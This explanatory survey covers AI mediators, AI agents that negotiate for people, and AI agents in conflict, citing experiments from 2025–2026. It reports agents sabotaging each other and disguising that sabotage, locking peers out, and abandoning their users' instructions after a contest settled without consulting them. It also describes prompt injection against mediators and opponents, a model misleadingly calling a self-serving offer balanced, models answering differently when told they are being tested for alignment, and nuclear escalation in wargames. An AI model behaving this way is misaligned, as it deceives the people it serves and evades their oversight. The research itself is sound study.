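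Kydd's *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* found that a mediator can be credible without being biased if it wants to keep a reputation for honesty, and that a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective at building trust between the two. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds that democratic governments have more to lose by deceiving, because their media are more likely to find out. A software mediator might not need bias to be credible if both sides could check that its program always reports what it finds.

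### The record of peace mediation

Mediators took part in 30 per cent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46 per cent of those after 1990, according to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite. Kydd cites a study of civil wars by Barbara Walter, who found that governments and rebels were 39 per cent more likely to bargain successfully when they had a mediator.

Comparing the success rates of mediated and unmediated talks can mislead, because mediators don't work on a random sample of disputes. Suppose that without help, easy disputes settle 90 per cent of the time and hard ones 20 per cent, and that a mediator raises the rate for hard disputes to 40 per cent. If the parties call a mediator for all the hard disputes and none of the easy ones, mediated talks will succeed 40 per cent of the time and unmediated talks 90 per cent, even though mediation doubles the chance of settling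 a hard dispute. If mediators instead choose cases that look easy, the comparison can overstate their effect. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to volunteer. He also argues, contrary to Kydd's model, that biased mediators are relatively ineffective.

A mediator who helps stop a war may not secure a lasting peace. Beardsley, in *The mediation dilemma*, concludes that mediation raises the risk of a later return to fighting, because a mediator can lead the parties to accept concessions they can't sustain. Social Science Space's *the study of conflict mediation by political scientists* (2012) summarises his finding that the trade-off between stopping the fighting and keeping the peace is starkest when mediators apply heavy pressure, and that several mediators together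 also do poorly at securing long-term peace. But *Dispute or Mediator?* finds that forceful and multilateral mediation is more effective, even after allowing for selection. Both results could hold if forceful mediators are good at securing agreements that don't last.

### Software that can forget or keep a secret

The buyer of a secret wants to see it before paying, but has no need to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem, and rivals face a version of it when proving a claim would expose the secret behind it. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that software, unlike people, might be able to prove that it has forgotten something. A buyer could send an agent to inspect the secret, and the agent would lose all memory of it unless the two sides made a deal.

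The seller must be sure that nobody has kept a copy. Schlegel and Sun propose running the agent in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The hardware can also prove cryptographically to outsiders which program is running. On recent Nvidia chips, this protection slows a language model by no more than 7 per cent. In the earlier example where B kept its war plans secret, A's agent could read the plans inside this environment, report only that B's cost was 10, and then be deleted.

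This arrangement needs several things to go right:

- The seal must hold. Researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing and memory use.
- Both sides must trust the chip's maker, which may be too much to ask of rival states.
- The agent's report must reveal no more than the parties agreed. A yes or no is safer than a paragraph, in which a language model could reveal part of the secret.
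- The documents must be genuine, because sealing a computer does nothing to stop B from loading it with false plans.

The parties can use cryptography instead of relying on the chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about some data is true without revealing anything else. A company could prove that its bank balance is above $10 million without disclosing the figure. Such a proof requires mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, a statement precise enough for a computer to check, and someone trustworthy, here the bank, to certify the data. It suits claims about balances and inventories much better than a claim that a war plan would work.

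None of these methods can verify a preference that exists only in a leader's mind. For such preferences, a sealed computer could still serve as the mediator that Hörner and colleagues describe, because it could keep reports secret and be committed in advance to quitting. However, the computer mediator in Casella and colleagues' experiment met both conditions and didn't produce more peace.

### Language models as mediators

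The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes how it works. People in small groups each write an opinion on a question. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election. The participants then rank the leading statements, criticise the winner, rank revised versions, and choose between the old winner and the new one.

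*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's. The margin is modest, and the participants were looking for common ground between political opinions, which gives people less reason to bluff than dividing money or territory does.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a mediator on negotiators with private information. Their 344 participants negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half the experiment, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side confidentially and drafted a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87 per cent of the time, and participants with the mediator rated their final agreements 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than those without one. The new deals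 rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the parties had not thought of or had not dared to raise.

The timing makes it safer to be candid. A buyer with a launch deadline will hide it while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more, but can reveal it once the price is fixed. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment with procurement auctions in which only 42 per cent of bidders recommended the buyer's preferred project location before the auction, while 94 per cent of winners did so afterwards. But the method helps only those who have already made a deal, so the seller with a cost of 40 and the buyer with a value of 60 would never reach the interview. People who expect a second round may also bargain harder in the first, because the first deal becomes their disagreement point.

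The evidence on getting angry people to settle is weaker. Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, staged 164 disputes over an online purchase. The parties failed to settle in 47 per cent of cases with an AI mediator, 54 per cent with none and 58 per cent with an untrained human, but these differences could be due to chance. The AI calmed the sellers, and it suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. The buyer was always a language model. The mediators could also see what each side cared about most, so the experiment didn't test whether they could get the parties to reveal private information. *ProMediConv* (2026), which tests models on 972 Chinese legal disputes, also reports persistent limitations.

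### Choosing the mediator, and gaming it

Whoever supplies the mediator may have interests of its own. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that a profit-maximising broker who controls the only channel for trade blocks some trades that the parties could have made without it. In the example with values from 0 to 100, the broker allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50, and the two together keep a quarter of the possible gain instead of 84 per cent. A company that sold both negotiating agents and the mediator between them would have similar temptations. To guard against this, rivals could each veto models from a list, or use an open model that both had tested. But a party that can test the mediator freely can also learn what to tell it to get a better deal.

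*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that participants can manipulate an AI mediator by planting text in their submissions that works as an instruction to the model. Such attacks can amplify one view or erase another, and they worked best when opinion was closely divided, which is when a mediator matters most. In tests on British politics, the models were easier to push towards conservative unionist positions than towards left-wing pro-independence ones. A mediator can therefore treat honest parties equally and still be easier for one side to manipulate. Detecting planted text and retraining the model reduced the problem substantially, though better detectors may prompt more sophisticated attacks.

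*Habermolt* (2026) gives the central model less power. Each person's agent can propose a statement, every agent ranks all the proposals, and a voting rule picks the winner. People no longer have to trust a single author, but the design brings back strategic voting, and loyal agents could be very good at it.

A mediator that aims for agreement may also find wording that both sides accept only because they interpret it differently. If a hospital and an insurer agreed that their software would contest bills only "where reasonable", they could both sign and be back in dispute within a week. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reviews similar criticisms of the Habermas Machine and argues that people must be able to trace and contest how the system used their views, as well as endorse the statement it produces. A mediator could check for differing interpretations by asking each side separately,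 before it signs, how the text applies to a hundred specific bills. A language model could write these test cases at little expense, but the answers might end a vague truce that both sides preferred to a fight.

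## What happens when AI agents negotiate for people

When each side knows only its own valuation of a good, even perfect bargainers miss some worthwhile trades. Theory is less informative about how far real AI agents fall short of that limit, or which principals they serve best. Several experiments since 2025 have measured this, and in one, people handed over real goods at the end.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a classified-advertisement market that the company set up in December 2025 for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each person's answers became the instructions for an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking back with the employees. They made 186 deals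 worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. When asked, 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

### Finding the deals worth making

A count of deals doesn't show how many good deals the agents missed, because that depends on what each person would have accepted. The employee who received the snowboard already owned the same model. His agent had guessed his taste very well but lacked this information.

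Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this kind of ignorance. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a better one. They also ranked ten books, and the researchers compared each person's ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61 per cent of pairs of books in the same order. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would achieve 50 per cent. Anthropic concludes that agents traded well with the information they had, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about their principals. If so, a longer interview might help people more than improving the agents' bargaining would.

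Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers assign the values. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave a buyer and a seller each a secret price limit, and up to ten rounds to agree on a price. Each of five models played both roles against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. Only 400 of the 600 listings had a price that suited both sides.

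The agents rarely broke their limits. When no good price existed, buyers agreed to overpay in at most 0.4 per cent of cases. Sellers agreed to a price below their minimum in 0 to 2.3 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Every agent had instructions to calculate its payoff before accepting an offer, which probably helped. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and whose agent bought it for $900.

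Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported in December on what appears to be the same study and described the five models as leading. They were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. All date from 2025, so their ranking now matters less than the tactics that worked.

### When knowing more leads to fewer trades

An agent needs to know its principal's limit, but the principal would usually prefer to keep that limit from the other side. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents should learn about each other. They ran ten models, including several released in 2026, through three kinds of market and told every agent to maximise its own gain. In the main experiments, each model dealt only with copies of itself.

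The largest losses came in a double auction. Three buyers and three sellers each wanted to trade one item, and each submitted a single price without seeing the others'. The highest bid was matched with the lowest asking price, the second-highest bid with the second-lowest asking price, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. In one version, the agents knew only the ranking of buyers by value and of sellers by cost. In another, they knew everyone's exact figures. The table gives the share of the possible gains the agents achieved.

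| Model | Rankings only | Exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

A buyer and seller can fail to trade because they know each other's valuations. Suppose an item is worth 90 to the buyer and costs the seller 30. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might cautiously bid 70 and the seller ask for 50, and they trade at 60. If both know both figures, the seller may ask for 80, since the buyer would still gain by paying it, and the buyer may bid 40 for the same reason. They then don't trade, and lose a joint gain of 60. Any price from 30 to 90 would be an equilibrium if both named it, but each prefers a different one, so the problem resembles Chicken.

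The agents' prices fit this explanation. With exact figures, sellers run by every model set asking prices further above their costs, and buyers run by every model but one bid further below their values. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the order of the bids would still have matched buyers and sellers well enough to achieve over 99 per cent of the gains, but bids fell short of asking prices. This happened most in markets with wide margins, where there was the most to bargain over. In markets with narrow margins, exact figures led several models to complete more trades.

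The auction was a harsh test because agents could not talk or try again. When a buyer and a seller could exchange six messages, exact figures improved the results for seven of the ten models, on a score that rewards both reaching agreement and sharing the gains evenly.

In a third market, two agents exchanged units of two resources that each valued differently. The effect of providing exact values depended on how well a model did without them. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 per cent of the possible gains when told only which resource the other side preferred, but only 90.8 per cent when told the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. GPT-6 Sol had almost no room to improve, so it used the extra detail mostly to demand better terms for itself. In markets where the second agent had more scope to do this, that agent gained 11.1 percentage points and the first lost 22.5.

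With ten resources, there are far more possible exchanges, and good ones are harder to find. In this setting, exact values helped nine of the ten models and made almost no difference to GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values in the two-resource market, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent. So it makes sense to share details when a good deal is hard to find, and to withhold them when the deal is obvious and only the price is left to negotiate.

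Exact values can sometimes help a mediator even when they hinder agents who negotiate directly. Erdogan and colleagues also had a mediator look for the exchange with the highest total gain, which took effect only if both agents accepted. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum gain in markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rankings alone. But the researchers supplied the true values, and real principals would have reason to exaggerate theirs.

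### Tone, toughness and the division of the gains

*Advancing AI Negotiations* is based on a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) ran 180,098 negotiations among these agents, over things such as the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They then had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on warmth (friendliness and understanding) and on dominance (firmness and assertiveness).

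Warm agents earned less from each deal but more on average, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms but more often failed to reach a deal. For example, an agent that closes 80 per cent of its negotiations and gets 45 out of 100 each time averages 36, while one that closes 60 per cent and gets 55 averages 33. In negotiations that were only about price, however, dominant agents claimed more on average, even counting failed negotiations.

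The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the warm agents' success. Participants chose their agents' tone, and those who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. The warm agents also asked more questions, which can reveal trades that an agent asking fewer would miss. And the ranking rewarded leaving the other side satisfied, so competitors had a reason to be pleasant that a company buying steel might not have.

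Bergemann and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. As a buyer, their most accommodating model, which conceded quickly, got the smallest share of the gains and closed the fewest deals. The most successful model, which as a seller opened far above its cost and then conceded in measured steps, had the highest share and the highest deal rate. The accommodating model may have lost deals because a buyer that quickly reaches its limit has nothing left to offer when the seller asks for a little more. The two results may still be compatible, since an agent can be warm in manner, for example by thanking the other side for its patience, while conceding very little on price. But the study compared only five models, so it is hard to separate the effect of a tactic from the general ability of the model that used it.

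It is difficult to train an agent both to win a large share of the gains and to close deals. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models on examples of negotiations, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against a stronger model brought the number of deals back up but reversed part of the increase in their share. The researchers blame the reward, which did not teach the models to tell a sensible refusal from a foolish acceptance. A principal who judges an agent by how many contracts it signs would also fail to distinguish the two.

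The order of moves can matter more than style. In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining game, the side that moved first also made the last offer, which the other side could only accept or reject. If both sides know the exact figures, theory predicts that the first mover will take nearly everything, because refusing the last offer leaves the other side with nothing. In games with only two messages, GPT-5.1 behaved almost exactly this way. As a seller, it got 97.3 per cent of the gains when it moved first and 0.4 per cent when it responded. When the agents knew only that some profitable price existed, its shares were 68.8 and 27.4 per cent.

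The prediction is the same for six messages, but most models moved towards an even split. Grok 4.7 did not, and its sellers still took 98.7 per cent when they went first. A principal might see the even-handed agents as fair or as giving up money they could have got. The experiment can't show how they would do against Grok 4.7, because the researchers matched only four of the ten models against each other and Grok 4.7 was not one of them.

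Agents may also fail to use their principal's strengths. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compared small OpenAI models with people in negotiating the sale of a house worth $235,000 to the buyer and $225,000 to the seller, and in other scenarios, some of which gave one side more power. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that people adjusted to the situation, while the models took extreme positions and aimed for fixed points whatever their leverage. This would undercut bargaining theories in which a better alternative earns better terms. A buyer with three other houses to choose from would gain little from having them, and a seller who had to move by Friday would lose less than usual from the deadline. The models were weak even for 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

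Some tactics work only on software. The agent that claimed the most value in the MIT competition used prompt injection, the planting of instructions that can also manipulate an AI mediator. It got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them whenever their offers fell short of what they had revealed they could give. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the agent ranked in the bottom 4 per cent for opponent satisfaction, which kept it from winning overall. In a one-off sale, the risk of leaving the other side dissatisfied would do little to deter the tactic. Whether it is lawful depends on the duties an agent owes the other side.

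The agent with the best combined results planned its strategy in private and guarded it against this kind of attack. It reached agreement 81 per cent of the time and was near the top on every measure. Ordinary deception is easier to catch. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' resource trades, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although the change would have raised GPT-5.1's own share from 26.7 to 93.3 per cent. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal.

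### When one side has the better agent

The employees in Project Deal did not know that they were taking part in four markets at once. Only one market led to real exchanges. In two of the markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. This made it possible to compare how the same person did with each model.

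People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so an item could cost roughly a quarter more if the seller had the better agent than if the buyer did. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the price difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities, because agents chose their own trading partners.

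The gap was smaller in the retail negotiations that Stanford HAI describes, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more, compared with about 12 per cent in Project Deal. A used bicycle has no well-known price, unlike shop goods, so negotiating skill can make more difference to what the buyer pays.

Anthropic claims that people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, did not notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, against 4.05 for people with Opus. But the survey was small. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Even if two-thirds of all users preferred Opus, a sample of 28 would fail to detect that preference more than half the time, so the survey doesn't settle whether people can notice a moderate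 disadvantage. Noticing one would be harder outside an experiment, because these employees could compare results from all four markets, while an ordinary customer sees only one.

Telling a weak agent to bargain aggressively did not help much. Sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less. Anthropic then re-ran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. The MIT competition shows that instructions can matter a good deal, but its participants spent days refining theirs. Most people selling a household item won't do that, and those who can pay an expert to do it will have another advantage.

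Bargaining between people has never been equal. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced traders got more of the gains and patient buyers paid less. *PieArena* (2026), which drew on 167 negotiating sessions at an elite business school, reports that the best models performed about as well as MBA students. Someone who hates haggling could therefore gain a lot from an agent, even one slightly worse than the seller's. If everyone used the same model, bargaining could become more equal than it has ever been.

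That depends on who can get the strong models. At the prices Bergemann and colleagues list, o3 cost about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3 for the same amount of text. But if a negotiation used 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 10,000 of output, the difference would be about 24 cents, much less than the $2.45 that a better agent saved a buyer in Project Deal. Few people would be unable to pay the extra 24 cents, though many might not know they needed the better model. The gap would be harder to close if a large company trained a negotiator on millions of its own past deals, or kept its best model to itself.

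Equal access to better agents could still be wasteful. Anthropic estimates that if a buyer and a seller both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price of an item rises by only 23 cents, because their advantages almost cancel out. Each side still has reason to upgrade whatever the other does, like the hospitals and insurers with their billing software. The upgrades are worth the money only if the better agents also find trades that the weaker ones would have missed.

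## What AI agents do when their instructions clash

The worst that agents haggling over a book or a bicycle can do to each other is refuse a deal. Agents that share a computer system can also wreck each other's work, and agents that command an army, real or simulated, can start a war. Researchers have observed these last two kinds of agents in situations where no outcome would satisfy everyone's instructions.

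### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment inspired by something the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had orders to translate one Python program into a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. None knew at first that the others existed. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model.

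Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents protected their own versions and sabotaged the others' more and more aggressively, and some disguised their sabotage as another agent's work. An episode ended by force if one agent shut the others out of the system, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. In the remaining episodes, the agents never settled.

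With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. With the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly".

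The 98 per cent figure describes only how episodes ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before undoing this and agreeing to a truce. The terms of such a truce could favour that agent, because the others would have nothing if the talks failed. Anthropic concludes that skill at tasks and skill at cooperating are separate traits, and that a more capable model can also use force sooner.

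### Whose interests a truce serves

When agents call a truce and ask a human what to do, they return the decision to the people who gave the conflicting instructions. In several Mythos 5 episodes, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by holding a contest to see which language made the program perform best. In one case, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and at one point in its reasoning it warned against being seen as "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

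Suppose each user values a version in their own language at 10, a version in another language at 6, and a program that nobody can finish at 0. Even the users whose agents lose are then better off than if the fight never ended. But a fair draw would be worth 7.3 to each user on average, so a contest that Rust was sure to win gives the Rust user 2.7 more than that and each of the others 1.3 less. If all three users work for one company, this may not matter much, because the company needs a single working program and performance is a sensible way to choose. If they are rivals, and a version in the wrong language is worth nothing to them, the losing agents gave up everything their users wanted.

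Powell objected to settling disputes by lottery because the loser still has reason to fight. The losing agents could have resumed fighting, but they put the agreement above their orders, so it held where Powell's argument implies it would fail. Some willingness to do this is useful, since nobody would make a deal with an agent that breaks its word whenever its principal would gain. But the agents had negotiated the contest without consulting their users, and a user who disliked the result could start a new agent with the old instructions.

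The agents were also copies of one model, which probably made it easier for all three to agree on what was fair. Agents from different developers might fail to agree on this, as separately trained agents often did in Stastny and colleagues' bargaining games. Agents can also agree too easily, as in Anthropic's pricing game, where competing sellers' agents soon settled on minimum prices.

Agents that stop fighting still have to clean up afterwards, and current agents are bad at this. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 600 computer tasks in which other agents' reports contradicted the facts or each other. The models could often spot the contradiction but had much more trouble repairing the damage. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully completed 28.7 per cent of the tasks. Even leading models failed more than 58 per cent of the closing steps, such as releasing a shared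 file or handing over a job. The agents in these tasks had conflicting information rather than conflicting principals, but three agents that agree to stand down must take the same kind of steps.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known test with military stakes, *AI Arms and Influence*, in which Claude often escalated further than it had signalled. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

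In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, invasion and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war.

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the deadline won. In both kinds of game, a side could also win at any point by gaining enough territory, and most games ended that way. The table's percentages are shares of each model's 14 appearances, where a game in which a model played itself counts as two appearances.

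| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the level of nuclear use | Reached the level of threatening cities | Reached all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached the level of nuclear use in every appearance with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of those without one, where opponents learned to take advantage of its restraint. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

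This finding rests on very few games. If deadlines made no difference to GPT-5.2, there would be about a 3 per cent chance of all six of its wins falling in the deadline games. That is fairly strong evidence that it did better in those games, but they also had different stories, such as an imminent enemy attack or a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, though he thinks the deadlines explain the change.

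The 95 per cent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. By Payne's count, at least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. That count may be slightly too high, because it seems to include every action above a certain level. Two of those actions are threats to launch a strategic strike, which a model could make before anyone had used a weapon.

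The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent backed down on the next turn only 27 per cent of the time.

### What the game itself contributed

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

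The rules help explain why the models refused to concede. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. A side that conceded while its opponent advanced therefore lost territory automatically. One side's gain was the other's loss, so there was no division that both would prefer to fighting on. The instructions also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the models were told that backing down would lead allies to defect, and in another that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation". The refusal to concede shows that these models would play such a game to win, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave if a settlement could benefit both sides.

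Games with a different design have had calmer results. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In a second game, League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without any demonstrations. Two games prove little, but the results surprised League and Dawson, who had expected escalation because of earlier research.

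The game also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that took the action knew the change was accidental. If each side takes ten such actions in a game, each with a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one accident is 88 per cent, close to the 86 per cent of games that had one.

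All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, but the program turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far. It adds that both games ended immediately after the accident, so the model could not respond. A real leader might have a few minutes to explain the mistake over a hotline, though that would be difficult.

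### Other tests, older and newer

The concern about escalation goes back to a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, as recounted in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In the study, five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made military and diplomatic decisions for simulated countries. All five escalated at first, sometimes with little warning. Peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones, and nuclear attacks were rare.

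Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack* reports that one model played every country in each of those games. The results therefore can't show how different models would treat each other. Another language model described the consequences of each action. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model acting as referee can cause escalation itself, because its descriptions determine what happens in the simulated world. Payne's fixed scoring avoided this problem but encouraged escalation in a different way.

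*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used written scenarios instead of a game. The researchers asked eight models to recommend one of several options in each of 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent of cases.

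Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the contrast with Payne's results can't come only from newer models. Part of it comes from counting over many turns, since a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would have a 33 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 turns. The rest probably comes from the setting, because a model answering a single question has no opponent to beat and no territory to lose.

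Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect the countries' real policies. In a smaller test, models could reject all the listed options. They did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation instead. Payne's models could propose a ceasefire but had no action for trading one concession for another.

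The eight models were already old by the end of 2026. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested 20 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and the average was 20.7. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, every model's score dropped and the average fell to 7.3. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, while civilian deaths were the most important for 12 with it. A government that chose a military adviser by its score on an announced safety test could therefore get a more warlike adviser than it expected.

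An agent's willingness to fight may also depend on whom it represents. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which models chose whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians. The strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 10 of 12 runs when it acted for the United States against China, but never when the countries were swapped and the wording stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so it may be limited to a few models. But if two rivals both used a model like Sonnet 5.5, one would have a much less loyal agent than the other and might find out only in a crisis.

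Compared with 2024, nuclear use now looks rare when models answer one question at a time. Researchers also know more about what raises the risk, such as deadlines and orders to win. Rivera and colleagues' finding of inconsistency has held up better than any specific escalation rate.

### Misread intentions, weak promises and other failures

The fight over the Python program began because each agent mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction. The agents' instructions were private information, but they were unusually easy to share. Unlike B, which had reason to lie about its cost of fighting, none of these agents gained by hiding its instructions, so a plain explanation was often enough to start a truce. Explanation could not remove the whole conflict, because the program could have only one final language. That made the program an indivisible stake, which the agents had to settle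 with a contest or a human decision.

In Payne's games, talking helped less because the models had reason to bluff. GPT-5.2 had often announced stronger action than it took, so Gemini discounted its warnings when GPT-5.2 was about to escalate. Gemini noted that the false alarms might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted restraint. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept making about 85 per cent of its decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Better models may therefore be harder to fool about facts they can check against other reports, but they have no such way to check an opponent's plan for the next turn.

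The deadlines resemble a commitment problem. A model that was behind on the last turn was about to lose everything, like a declining power facing a sudden shift in strength, and the leader had no way to promise it a share afterwards. In another scenario, the instructions stated that whoever struck first would probably survive, which is Powell's first-strike advantage. The fight over the program may have had a similar feature, because an agent that paused to negotiate risked being locked out. But a Mythos Preview agent that considered locking out the others gave a different reason, that the fight might otherwise be endless.

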